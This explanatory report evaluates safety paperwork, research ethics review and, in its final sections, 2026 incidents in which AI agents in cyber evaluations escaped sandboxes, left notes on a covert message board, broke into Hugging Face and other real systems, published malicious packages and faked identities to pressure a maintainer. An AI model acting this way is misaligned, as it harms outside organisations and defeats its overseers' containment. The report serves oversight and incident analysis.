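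The result on heedfulness is less solid. The researchers put any behaviour they saw more than 50 times in the same top category, so they would have missed an increase from 60 to 100. Some of their markers, such as eating ice cream to cool down or calling a colleague "mate", have little to do with noticing hazards. The study also did not compare injuries, and 80 workers would have had too few in six months for a useful comparison. Havinga and colleagues conclude that there is no plausible way for the cards to improve safety, but a study of one site cannot establish that. Still, a strict reading of company policy would have required over 2,000 cards a month there, and it is reasonable to expect some evidence of benefit from that much paperwork.

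These workers may have misused the cards, but they had agreed to the rules, knew that the intensive phase would be short and had a researcher watching. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, in which people looked for hazards in pictures, fewer than half of the participants used the questionnaire in front of them. If people misuse a form even under these conditions, an institution should expect them to misuse it in everyday work.

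Workers who supported the cards nearly always thought the cards helped somebody else, such as novices or people with riskier jobs, but the people doing the riskier jobs didn't think the cards helped them. A research institution that asks its staff whether a risk form is useful "in general" may therefore get a favourable answer even if none of them finds it useful. It would do better to ask them when the form last changed what they did.

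### Safety paperwork and blame

During the ban, a crew about to start a risky and unfamiliar job filled in cards anyway because they thought it "better to be compliant than sorry", although the rules no longer required them. On another day, heavy pipes fell from a crane, and site managers then told the same crew to fill in cards again as protection.

Drew Rae, one of the Take 5 researchers, had earlier proposed a distinction that fits this behaviour. In *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), he and David Provan define *safety work* as whatever people do in the name of safety, and the *safety of work* as how well the job itself avoids harming anyone. Safety work can improve the safety of work, for instance when someone fits a guard to a saw. But organisations also do it to show regulators, clients or courts that they take safety seriously, and may continue whether or not it prevents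 injuries. A committee that counts the protocols it reviews each year is measuring safety work, and could easily mistake a high count for evidence that fewer people are getting hurt.

The cards were poor tools for prevention because what people wrote on them had little to do with the work, and they were poor evidence for accountability for much the same reason. Investigators do examine the cards after accidents, but workers told the researchers that it was common to update a card, or write one from scratch, after something went wrong. Some also changed the scene to make it look as if more controls had been in place. An investigator who relies on such a card may blame or clear the wrong person.

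Havinga and colleagues therefore urge investigators to stop examining the cards, so that workers no longer need them to protect themselves. Research institutions would struggle to apply this advice to approved protocols, because the protocol is often the only standard for judging what a researcher did. They could more easily apply it to informal notes in which a team lists its worries before an experiment.

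In a 1960s forerunner of these cards, supervisors in Quebec's mines visited each pair of workers, checked the workplace and equipment, discussed a safety topic and left a completed card. Senior managers later inspected and signed the card. Nobody seems to have measured whether that system reduced injuries, but a visit from someone who could get a fault repaired was more likely to reduce them than a form that workers completed alone.

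### Certified safety systems

OHSAS 18001 was the safety standard that ISO 45001 is based on. To earn a certificate, an organisation had to identify hazards, assess risks, train staff and satisfy an outside auditor that its system worked as described, but it did not have to show a low injury rate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 to the US government's injury survey. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, a selection effect. To estimate what certification added, the researchers matched each certified workplace with others that had looked about equally likely to seek it, then compared the changes in both groups. After certification, workplaces had 20% fewer injury and illness cases than expected from the change in the matched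 group, and 24% fewer cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

A Danish study published the same year found no such improvement. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones. The certified workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15% lower risk three years after it. Employers that got certified may already have been safer, or they may have made their improvements while preparing for the audit. The estimates are also imprecise. If they are roughly independent, the data can't rule out a further fall of around 15% in severe accidents.

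Both studies may be right about their own countries, since American employers probably had more room to improve than Danish ones. A formal system can also help more in some kinds of work than in others. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found larger gains where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning a fault in one step quickly affects the next. Some research, such as a large clinical trial, is like that, but the work of a three-person laboratory usually isn't.

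Matching doesn't remove every kind of selection. Levine gave Congress an example based on an OSHA programme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 firms with average rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have improved by luck, and only those can join. Members will then have low injury rates and an apparent record of improvement, both produced by the admission rule. A funder that gives lighter review to laboratories with clean records could likewise mistake the effect of selection for a benefit of its policy.

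### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that the patient received antibiotics on time and that no sponge is missing. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied the checklist's introduction at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

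Many health systems then made checklists compulsory. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range includes a useful benefit, but not one as large as in the first study.

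Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, without a control group, so either could be misleading. The eight hospitals had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching. They also started with higher death rates than Ontario's hospitals, so they had more room to improve. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported near-perfect compliance, but such figures may be unreliable. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 children's operations at a hospital that recorded 100% compliance with the checks before the first cut. On average, staff carried out about four of the 13 checks.

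Later studies with better comparisons suggest that the checklist can work if hospitals introduce it carefully. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order, so that those still waiting served as controls. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017) compared 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme with 44 that did not. Death rates after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the hospitals that completed the programme and hardly changed in the others. The hospitals that volunteered may have been improving anyway, so the Norwegian trial is the better evidence. The most likely explanation for Ontario's disappointing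 result is that a government can much more easily require hospitals to report using a checklist than make surgical teams stop and talk.

### What carries over to research

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), a review of 100 studies, found the largest benefits from engineering controls, especially those that work without anyone deciding to use them. Changes to a whole organisation worked better than attempts to change individual behaviour, and training achieved little without other measures. Enforcement had smaller but more consistent effects. The review's last search was in 2015 and only 16 of the studies were randomised trials, so its ranking of interventions is more reliable than its exact effect estimates.

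Of these measures, physical barriers probably carry over best to research. Research hazards are often unfamiliar, but a barrier can stop a danger nobody has listed, as long as the danger takes the expected route. A sealed cabinet contains an unknown virus just as well as a known one, and an AI agent on a computer with no outside connection can't attack a stranger's server. But the cabinet only works if people use it, and most of the accidental releases in the federal breakdown happened outside one. A committee with time for only one improvement should therefore look for a control that doesn't rely on the researcher remembering it.

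The evidence on inspections in other workplaces applies partly to research laboratories. Most laboratories contain ordinary hazards, such as missing guards and badly stored chemicals, and an inspector should be about as good at finding these in a university as in a factory. She will be less help with a new procedure, because no standard exists for it, but she can still check whether the team is following its approved plan. The inspection studies mostly compared a visit with no visit, whereas the German trial by Brosteanu and colleagues compared heavy monitoring with lighter monitoring and found little difference in violations. An institution that never visits its laboratories would therefore probably gain more from starting than one that visits monthly would gain from doubling its visits. Even if visits reduce cuts and strains, that doesn't prove that a rare disaster has become less likely.

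Specific checklists suit the repeated parts of research. When the surgical checklist works, it does so because surgeons know from millions of operations which omissions kill patients. Laboratories have similar knowledge about steps such as killing bacteria before shipping them or confirming a drug dose, and CDC's anthrax accident involved such a step. For an experiment that nobody has tried before, a checklist can cover only the familiar steps, and completing it may make the team too confident about the rest.

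Generic forms have the weakest record, but the Take 5 study did not test committee review. A committee reads the plan in advance and can refuse it, so its review is more like a work permit, and the study did not test whether permits prevent injuries. Workers also thought the cards made most sense for unfamiliar tasks, which are common in research. The negative result applies more directly to forms that researchers complete alone and nobody reads, such as an annual statement that nothing has changed. An institution can check its own forms with little effort by comparing a sample with the actual experiments. If researchers copied most of the text from last year and the controls listed on the form aren't in the room, the form is probably not preventing incidents.

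Better targeting may be the hardest lesson to apply to research review. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the most benefit, and nearly as many by inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries. Their model used each workplace's past injuries, size and industry. A new experiment has no injury record, and a laboratory's record is usually too short to predict much. For now, reviewers have to rank projects by the type of hazard and how badly a failure could hurt someone. They won't know how good that ranking is until institutions record incidents alongside it.

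## Ethics review of AI research at conferences and universities

AI conferences have tried several of the tools that factories and hospitals use. They first required a written form, then a checklist, and later let reviewers raise formal objections. These steps usually come after the experiments are finished, but a few universities review AI projects before they begin.

### From impact statements to ethics flags

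In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers expect computer scientists to discuss the possible harms of their work as well as the benefits. NeurIPS took up the idea in 2020 with impact statements. In 2021 it published ethics guidelines and replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed possible harms. Of about 9,000 submissions that year, NeurIPS accepted several conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to Nishi and colleagues.

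Reviewers at ICLR flagged 107 submissions for ethics concerns in 2022. Organisers screened 190 flagged papers in 2023, and reviewers flagged 1,100 submissions in 2026. The conference also grew several-fold between 2022 and 2026, so the increase in flags is weak evidence that research became more harmful.

Authors usually answer the checklist when the paper is nearly finished, a bit like filling in a Take 5 safety card after the job. The checklist could still prevent harm in later projects if researchers remember the questions and plan for them. For example, someone who knows that a conference will ask about consent may make sure to obtain it. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

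### What authors changed after a flag

ICLR publishes every submission and its reviews, including rejected ones, so outsiders can see what happens after a reviewer flags a paper. In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues reported that reviewers had flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later versions of these by title, author and abstract, read 601 likely matches and confirmed 446. For each confirmed match, they checked whether the authors had changed the part the reviewer had objected to.

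| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

"Procedures" covers matters such as consent, access to data and how authors release their work. "Methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design. Authors changed procedures or methods in 76 papers (17%), for example by removing personal identifiers, seeking consent or IRB review, or adding safety evaluations. In papers where the changes were mainly in wording, authors revised their claims, limitations or discussion of harms but not the work itself.

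The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers mentioned ethics, while the others wrote about technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a higher score than the others did. An author who read those reviews could reasonably conclude that the paper was not rejected because of ethics.

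Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview. One compared peer review to a coin flip. Another accepted some of the criticism and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of annotation, but thought the main complaint was about presentation. These interviews illustrate how some authors think, but three volunteers are too few to show how common any attitude is.

The 17% may understate the effect of flags, because nobody knows what happened to the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Many probably reappeared in a form the search missed or haven't reappeared yet, but some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. If one in ten did, flags would have stopped 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 in which authors changed the research. The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted. Reviewers have the most influence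 over those, since organisers can require changes before publication.

The 17% may also be too high, because the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Researchers revise rejected papers anyway, and might add a safety evaluation to satisfy a technical reviewer. If 10% of unflagged papers changed in similar ways, flags would account for only 7 percentage points. Of the 25 papers the team read closely, it classed six as cases where the relevant practice already existed. Some flags are also mistaken, and authors do nothing wrong by ignoring those.

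Even a real change in methods may not prevent an incident. Removing names from a dataset probably protects people, but better annotation may only make the dataset more accurate. Nobody counted the harm done by the original or revised projects. The study is good evidence for the narrower point that researchers usually leave their research as it was after a paper is rejected.

Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the issue without seeing the first verdict. This would mostly help accountability, because authors could no longer avoid an ethics question by submitting to a different conference. They also propose an ethics submission before the full paper. This is more likely to prevent harm if it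 comes before the experiments, but conferences would then have to review many projects that never become papers. A conference could test the disclosure rule fairly easily by applying it to a random half of resubmissions and comparing what the authors changed.

### Ethics in computer security research

Computer security conferences tightened their ethics review after a scandal over an experiment on Linux developers. Researchers tested, without the developers' consent, whether someone could slip flawed code into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Peer reviewers advised the researchers to contact their IRB, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper, but the researchers later withdrew it amid criticism. Of the bodies involved, only the IRB could have required changes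 to the plan, and the researchers consulted it too late.

Several conferences then set up their own ethics committees. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Many of those were theoretical papers or system designs and may not have needed any. Of the 116 papers on research with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Researchers seem to discuss ethics most often when a rule already requires approval.

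The team also interviewed 24 security researchers, who described decisions that never appear in published papers. Several had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated attacks but doubted that anyone could ethically do so on a university network. Another had changed the design of a measurement study to avoid disrupting fragile older networks. Such decisions could prevent more harm than anything a conference does later.

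It is unclear how much formal review contributed to them. Most interviewees had learned about ethics from advisers, colleagues and experience. Some found their review boards helpful, but boards often lacked the expertise to assess technical studies. All 24 interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most researchers do.

Many interviewees wanted a standing body to advise researchers while they design a study, though nobody knew who would staff or fund it. USENIX Security, another of the four conferences, began requiring a discussion of ethics in every 2025 submission and gave authors extra space for it. Its guidelines encourage researchers to think about ethics early and to consider abandoning a study. Early advice could prevent harm if researchers read it in time. The compulsory discussion is less promising because authors can easily copy it from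 their last paper, as one interviewee feared.

### Review before funding at Stanford

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review can assess projects before researchers start work. Applicants to a participating grant programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, including to particular groups, and commit to ways of reducing them. If the faculty panel is not satisfied, it works with the applicants to improve the statement and the plan. Applicants receive no money until they complete the process.

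This review covers some harms that an IRB must ignore, such as the long-range effects of a finding. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve affected people, dual use, and unrepresentative data. Researchers can still act on all of these at the proposal stage, whereas replacing an unrepresentative dataset later may mean repeating the whole study.

The team that built the review evaluated it over one year with a large AI grant programme. In a survey, 58% of researchers felt that it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to use it again. The interval is wide enough that the true share could be well under half. The researchers were also judging a process that their funding depended on, and a researcher who had added one paragraph to the proposal could sincerely say that the review had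 influenced the design.

The 58% reflects what researchers felt, while the 17% in the study of ICLR papers reflects what outsiders could find in the papers, so comparing the two doesn't show that early review works better. The case for early review rests more on its timing and its control of funding. No later evaluation seems to have checked whether researchers kept their promises or whether the funded projects did less harm. Stanford could check the promises with fairly little effort by comparing each statement with the project a year or two later.

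### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Early review does not help much if researchers can ignore it. In April 2024, researchers asked an ethics committee at the University of Zurich to review four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, including one that would use AI chatbots in online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee considered the chatbot study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university described this advice in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and added that such recommendations are not legally binding.

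The researchers ran the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and nobody told its users or moderators about the study in advance. According to Synopsis, a University of Lausanne site, there were nearly 1,800 AI-written comments in more than 1,000 discussions. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

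To make some arguments more persuasive, the researchers had another AI model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. They falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent. The researchers did read every comment before posting it, to check that it was not harmful.

The researchers also departed from the plan the committee had seen. According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum moderators' public account, they switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee. The committee's rules made this easy. The University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), which sets out those rules, provides for a positive, negative or conditional opinion but lists no power to stop a study or inspect it later. Researchers can apply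 for a group of studies before they have settled all the details, and "should" apply again if a change raises a new ethical concern. In contrast, researchers need a US IRB's approval before making changes, although an IRB might have classed this study as minimal risk and waived consent.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators complained to the university. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee could not legally prevent publication. The university initially defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After the moderators told users in April, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish and later apologised.

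Nobody seems to have measured whether the experiment harmed its subjects. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disputed that it was low-risk and called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants even of low risks, and by that standard the study wronged people even if it did not upset them.

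The committee had identified the main problems seven months before the study started, but there is no sign that its advice prevented any of them. The advice may have improved the other three studies or prompted the researchers to check comments by hand, but there is no public evidence of either. If the committee had had binding powers, it could have required another design. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the same forum. An offline test avoids deceiving people, though it can't show how they respond in a live debate.

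The advice was more useful afterwards, because the researchers could not easily plead ignorance and everyone else had a standard for judging what they did. But it did not settle who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university maintained that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its staff or students was working on it by then. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether the university or the individuals had conducted the research. The university also declined to name the researchers, so the public could not question them.

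The committee promised to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The University of Zurich's September 2025 guidance for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, does not mention these communities, though the committee may consult them in practice. It requires researchers who collect data covertly to explain the deception straight afterwards and get written consent to use the data. But it still allows group applications for up to four years and lets researchers decide whether a change needs another review, so another team could depart from its plan in much the same way.

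### An automated ethics reviewer

AI agents can now carry out much of a research project themselves, and some developers have given them an automated ethics reviewer. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents discuss an idea, use simulated scientific tools and write a paper. Before the system releases the paper, an AI reviewer checks it against norms drawn from the ethics guidelines of NeurIPS and another conference, and the system revises the draft.

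To test the reviewer, the team took 20 risky tasks from each of six scientific fields and scored the papers before and after revision with its own rubric. The average ethics score rose by 44.4%. The score measures how a paper reads, and the reviewer acts only once the work is finished, so a system could raise the score by adding a paragraph about hazards and safeguards without changing the experiment. Nishi and colleagues would class such a revision as mainly wording.

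The scoring may also favour the reviewer. Zhu and colleagues gave their safety scorer a prompt similar to the reviewer's. If they did the same for the ethics scores, a revised paper could score well just because the system had corrected the problems the scorer was prompted to check. Scores from experts who did not know which version they were reading would be more convincing, though the experts too would be judging the paper's text.

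Another of the team's experiments shows that a safety score can be misleading. On 20 biology tasks, the full system averaged 4.83 out of 5 for safety, compared with 3.30 for a version that did not screen requests. But the full system refused 18 of the tasks, and the team gave each refusal a 5, so a system that refused every request would have scored 5. The two papers the full system did write must have averaged about 3.3, no better than the version without screening. The refusals may still have been right, since the team chose the tasks for their risks.

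The tests of a separate monitor, which watches how the agents use tools, come closer to measuring whether research is safer because they score actions. When a user gave malicious instructions, the monitor raised the share of tool uses that followed safety rules from 5.8% to 47.5%. With ordinary users the share rose only from 43.3% to 50.0%, which could easily be chance if each figure comes from the benchmark's 120 tool tasks. About half of the tool uses still broke the rules with the monitor, although all the tools were simulated. A similar test of the ethics reviewer would give it project plans before any experiment, some with known hazards and some harmless, and count the hazards it missed and the harmless plans it rejected.

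## Prior risk assessment in three AI research incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents in their cyber evaluations had acted against real people or organisations. All three had given the danger some thought. AISI had weighed the risk of letting agents use the internet, Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, and OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents. Cyber evaluations usually fall outside committee review, so each organisation relied mainly on its own judgement.

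In each test, agents had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated system. To find out the most a model can do, researchers usually switch off the filters that stop the public from using it for hacking. With those filters off, the experiment's safety depends heavily on what the agent can reach.

### AISI and the open internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because they had to download tools and because a human attacker would have access too. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time. AISI already limited agents' network access in its other evaluations.

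In July, AISI ran seven models 122 times in all to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of those runs, taking 19 separate out-of-bounds actions by AISI's count. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

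AISI had made two other mistakes in setting up the test. In some runs, faulty instructions misled the agent into thinking the task had no permitted solution. AISI had also not told agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law, a legal news service, which cites the institute's technical report. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the misbehavior.

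The behaviour began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation itself, which could have detected the behaviour sooner.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. This was partly because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

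### Anthropic and the machines that were online

Anthropic ran some of its tests in environments built by a partner company, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither realised this until Anthropic searched its records in July.

Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July count hit the same company, which shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and entered a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

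In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about one in twenty runs.

The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, brings the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it could no longer reach its target, and tried seven more times later in the run. It couldn't end the task and instead broke into outside systems.

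Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and had found the first three incidents by July 24. The earliest of those dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth, from January, had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene.

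### OpenAI and the missed warnings

OpenAI intended its agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package library with a limited outside connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox, the isolated computers on which the agents ran. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the library.

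There had been warnings for weeks:

- **May:** Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the library, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and some instances of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
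- **July 4 and 5:** Heavy use by agents crashed the library. Investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it.
- **July 7:** Cyber evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Others in the company had known about it since late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the May observation and the June alert among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary uses "should have".

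Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account on a second service and broke into a customer's application on a third. Within OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

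Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert at OpenAI on July 19 prompted an investigation, and the company traced the attack to its agents a day later.

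### Why the rates cannot be compared

One could compare how often agents went out of bounds at the three organisations. For OpenAI, the best source is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group. It estimates that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

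| Organisation | Out of bounds | Total | What counts | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs | 122 runs | Any out-of-scope action against outsiders, even if it failed | Open by design |
| Anthropic, July count | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | Breaking into a real organisation's systems | Open by mistake on some machines |
| OpenAI | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands of agents | Taking part in the attack on Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents found a way out |

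The rates are about 8% for AISI, 0.004% for Anthropic and between 1% and 4% for OpenAI. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but this difference is almost no evidence of which organisation was more careful.

One reason is that every AISI agent could use the internet, whereas Anthropic's total covers all the runs in which it thought Claude could have got online. If only 1,000 of those runs had really been connected, the rate would be 0.6%, about 140 times higher. Another reason is that AISI counted failed attempts. Its most serious attempts failed, so it might have counted few runs or none under Anthropic's definition.

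The choice of models also affected the rate. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its AISI runs, while the other six models did so in one of 79 runs combined. Leaving out Mythos 5 would have brought AISI's overall rate down to near 1%.

The runs were also not independent. One AISI agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for AISI's rate would be roughly 4% to 15%, but the real uncertainty is larger. The problem is worse at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

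Finally, the searches differed in thoroughness. AISI combined automated scans with expert reading of a small set of runs. Anthropic relied on an automated search of a much larger set, and its first search missed an incident.

### What a better review would have caught

AISI's main failure was to keep relying on a decision that may have been reasonable for earlier models after the models had become much stronger. Anthropic's was to assume that the machines were offline without confirming it. OpenAI's was to not pass on a warning to the people who needed it. This summary is simplified, because OpenAI also assumed too much about its sandbox, but it helps to show what kind of review might have worked.

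A better prior review could probably have caught AISI's mistake. The approval for open internet access could have expired whenever a much more capable model arrived. The reviewer could have asked which sites the agent needed for downloads and blocked the rest, without having to predict that it would create fake people. That would have made the test somewhat less realistic, which matters when the aim is to learn what an attacker could do with a model, but AISI could have noted that the result might understate the model's ability.

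AISI also had some public warning. On July 21, four days before AISI's agents first went out of bounds, OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked a real company during a cyber evaluation. That was enough time to pause a test, though little time to redesign one.

A conventional review would probably have missed Anthropic's mistake, because the form would have stated that the machines were offline and everyone involved would have agreed. Trying to connect to an outside address from inside the test machine would have helped. This takes minutes and doesn't require predicting how Claude will behave. Anthropic lists checking every internet path beforehand among the steps that could have prevented the incidents. The CDC laboratory that sent out live anthrax in 2014 made a similar error by relying on a weak test to confirm that the bacteria were dead. Test machines change often, so the connection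 check should run automatically before every evaluation.

OpenAI's case is the hardest for prior review because no reviewer could have listed software flaws that nobody had discovered. A good reviewer might still have worried about a library that many agents shared and that could reach the internet, and asked what would stop the agents if the library failed. It is hard to know whether an extra barrier would have stopped these agents.

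The best chance for review came on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its evaluations. By then the company had much more evidence than any reviewer has before a first experiment. The responders had closed the particular route they found, which was sensible if they thought they were dealing with one software fault. Someone who also knew what happened in May and June would have had reason to ask why agents kept looking for ways out, and whether they would find another. A review at the restart that brought the responders together with people who knew that history might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

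Passing on the warning might not have been enough unless someone also treated it as a reason to stop the run. The staff who handled the June 27 alert knew about the message board and still let the run continue.

Two simple questions would have been worth asking at all three organisations. One is whether the task has a permitted solution. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was using, came with a warning that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Several of the runs at Anthropic also went wrong after Claude could not reach its intended target.

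The other question is whether anyone has told the agent which systems it may access. AISI had not, and none of Anthropic's four prompts did. After its incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. That is a large benefit for little effort, although OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

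Instructions alone are still a weak barrier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of AISI's test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

### What testing the model beforehand showed

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. This *pre-release auditing* is another kind of prior assessment, but it examines the agent rather than the experiment. Anthropic writes that the auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested a model on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added such a test.

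Anthropic had weak evidence of a problem with Mythos 5 before releasing it. It had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without tasks that taught it to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. An outside reviewer with the same results would have struggled to justify an objection, because the tests could not distinguish a small real decline from chance.

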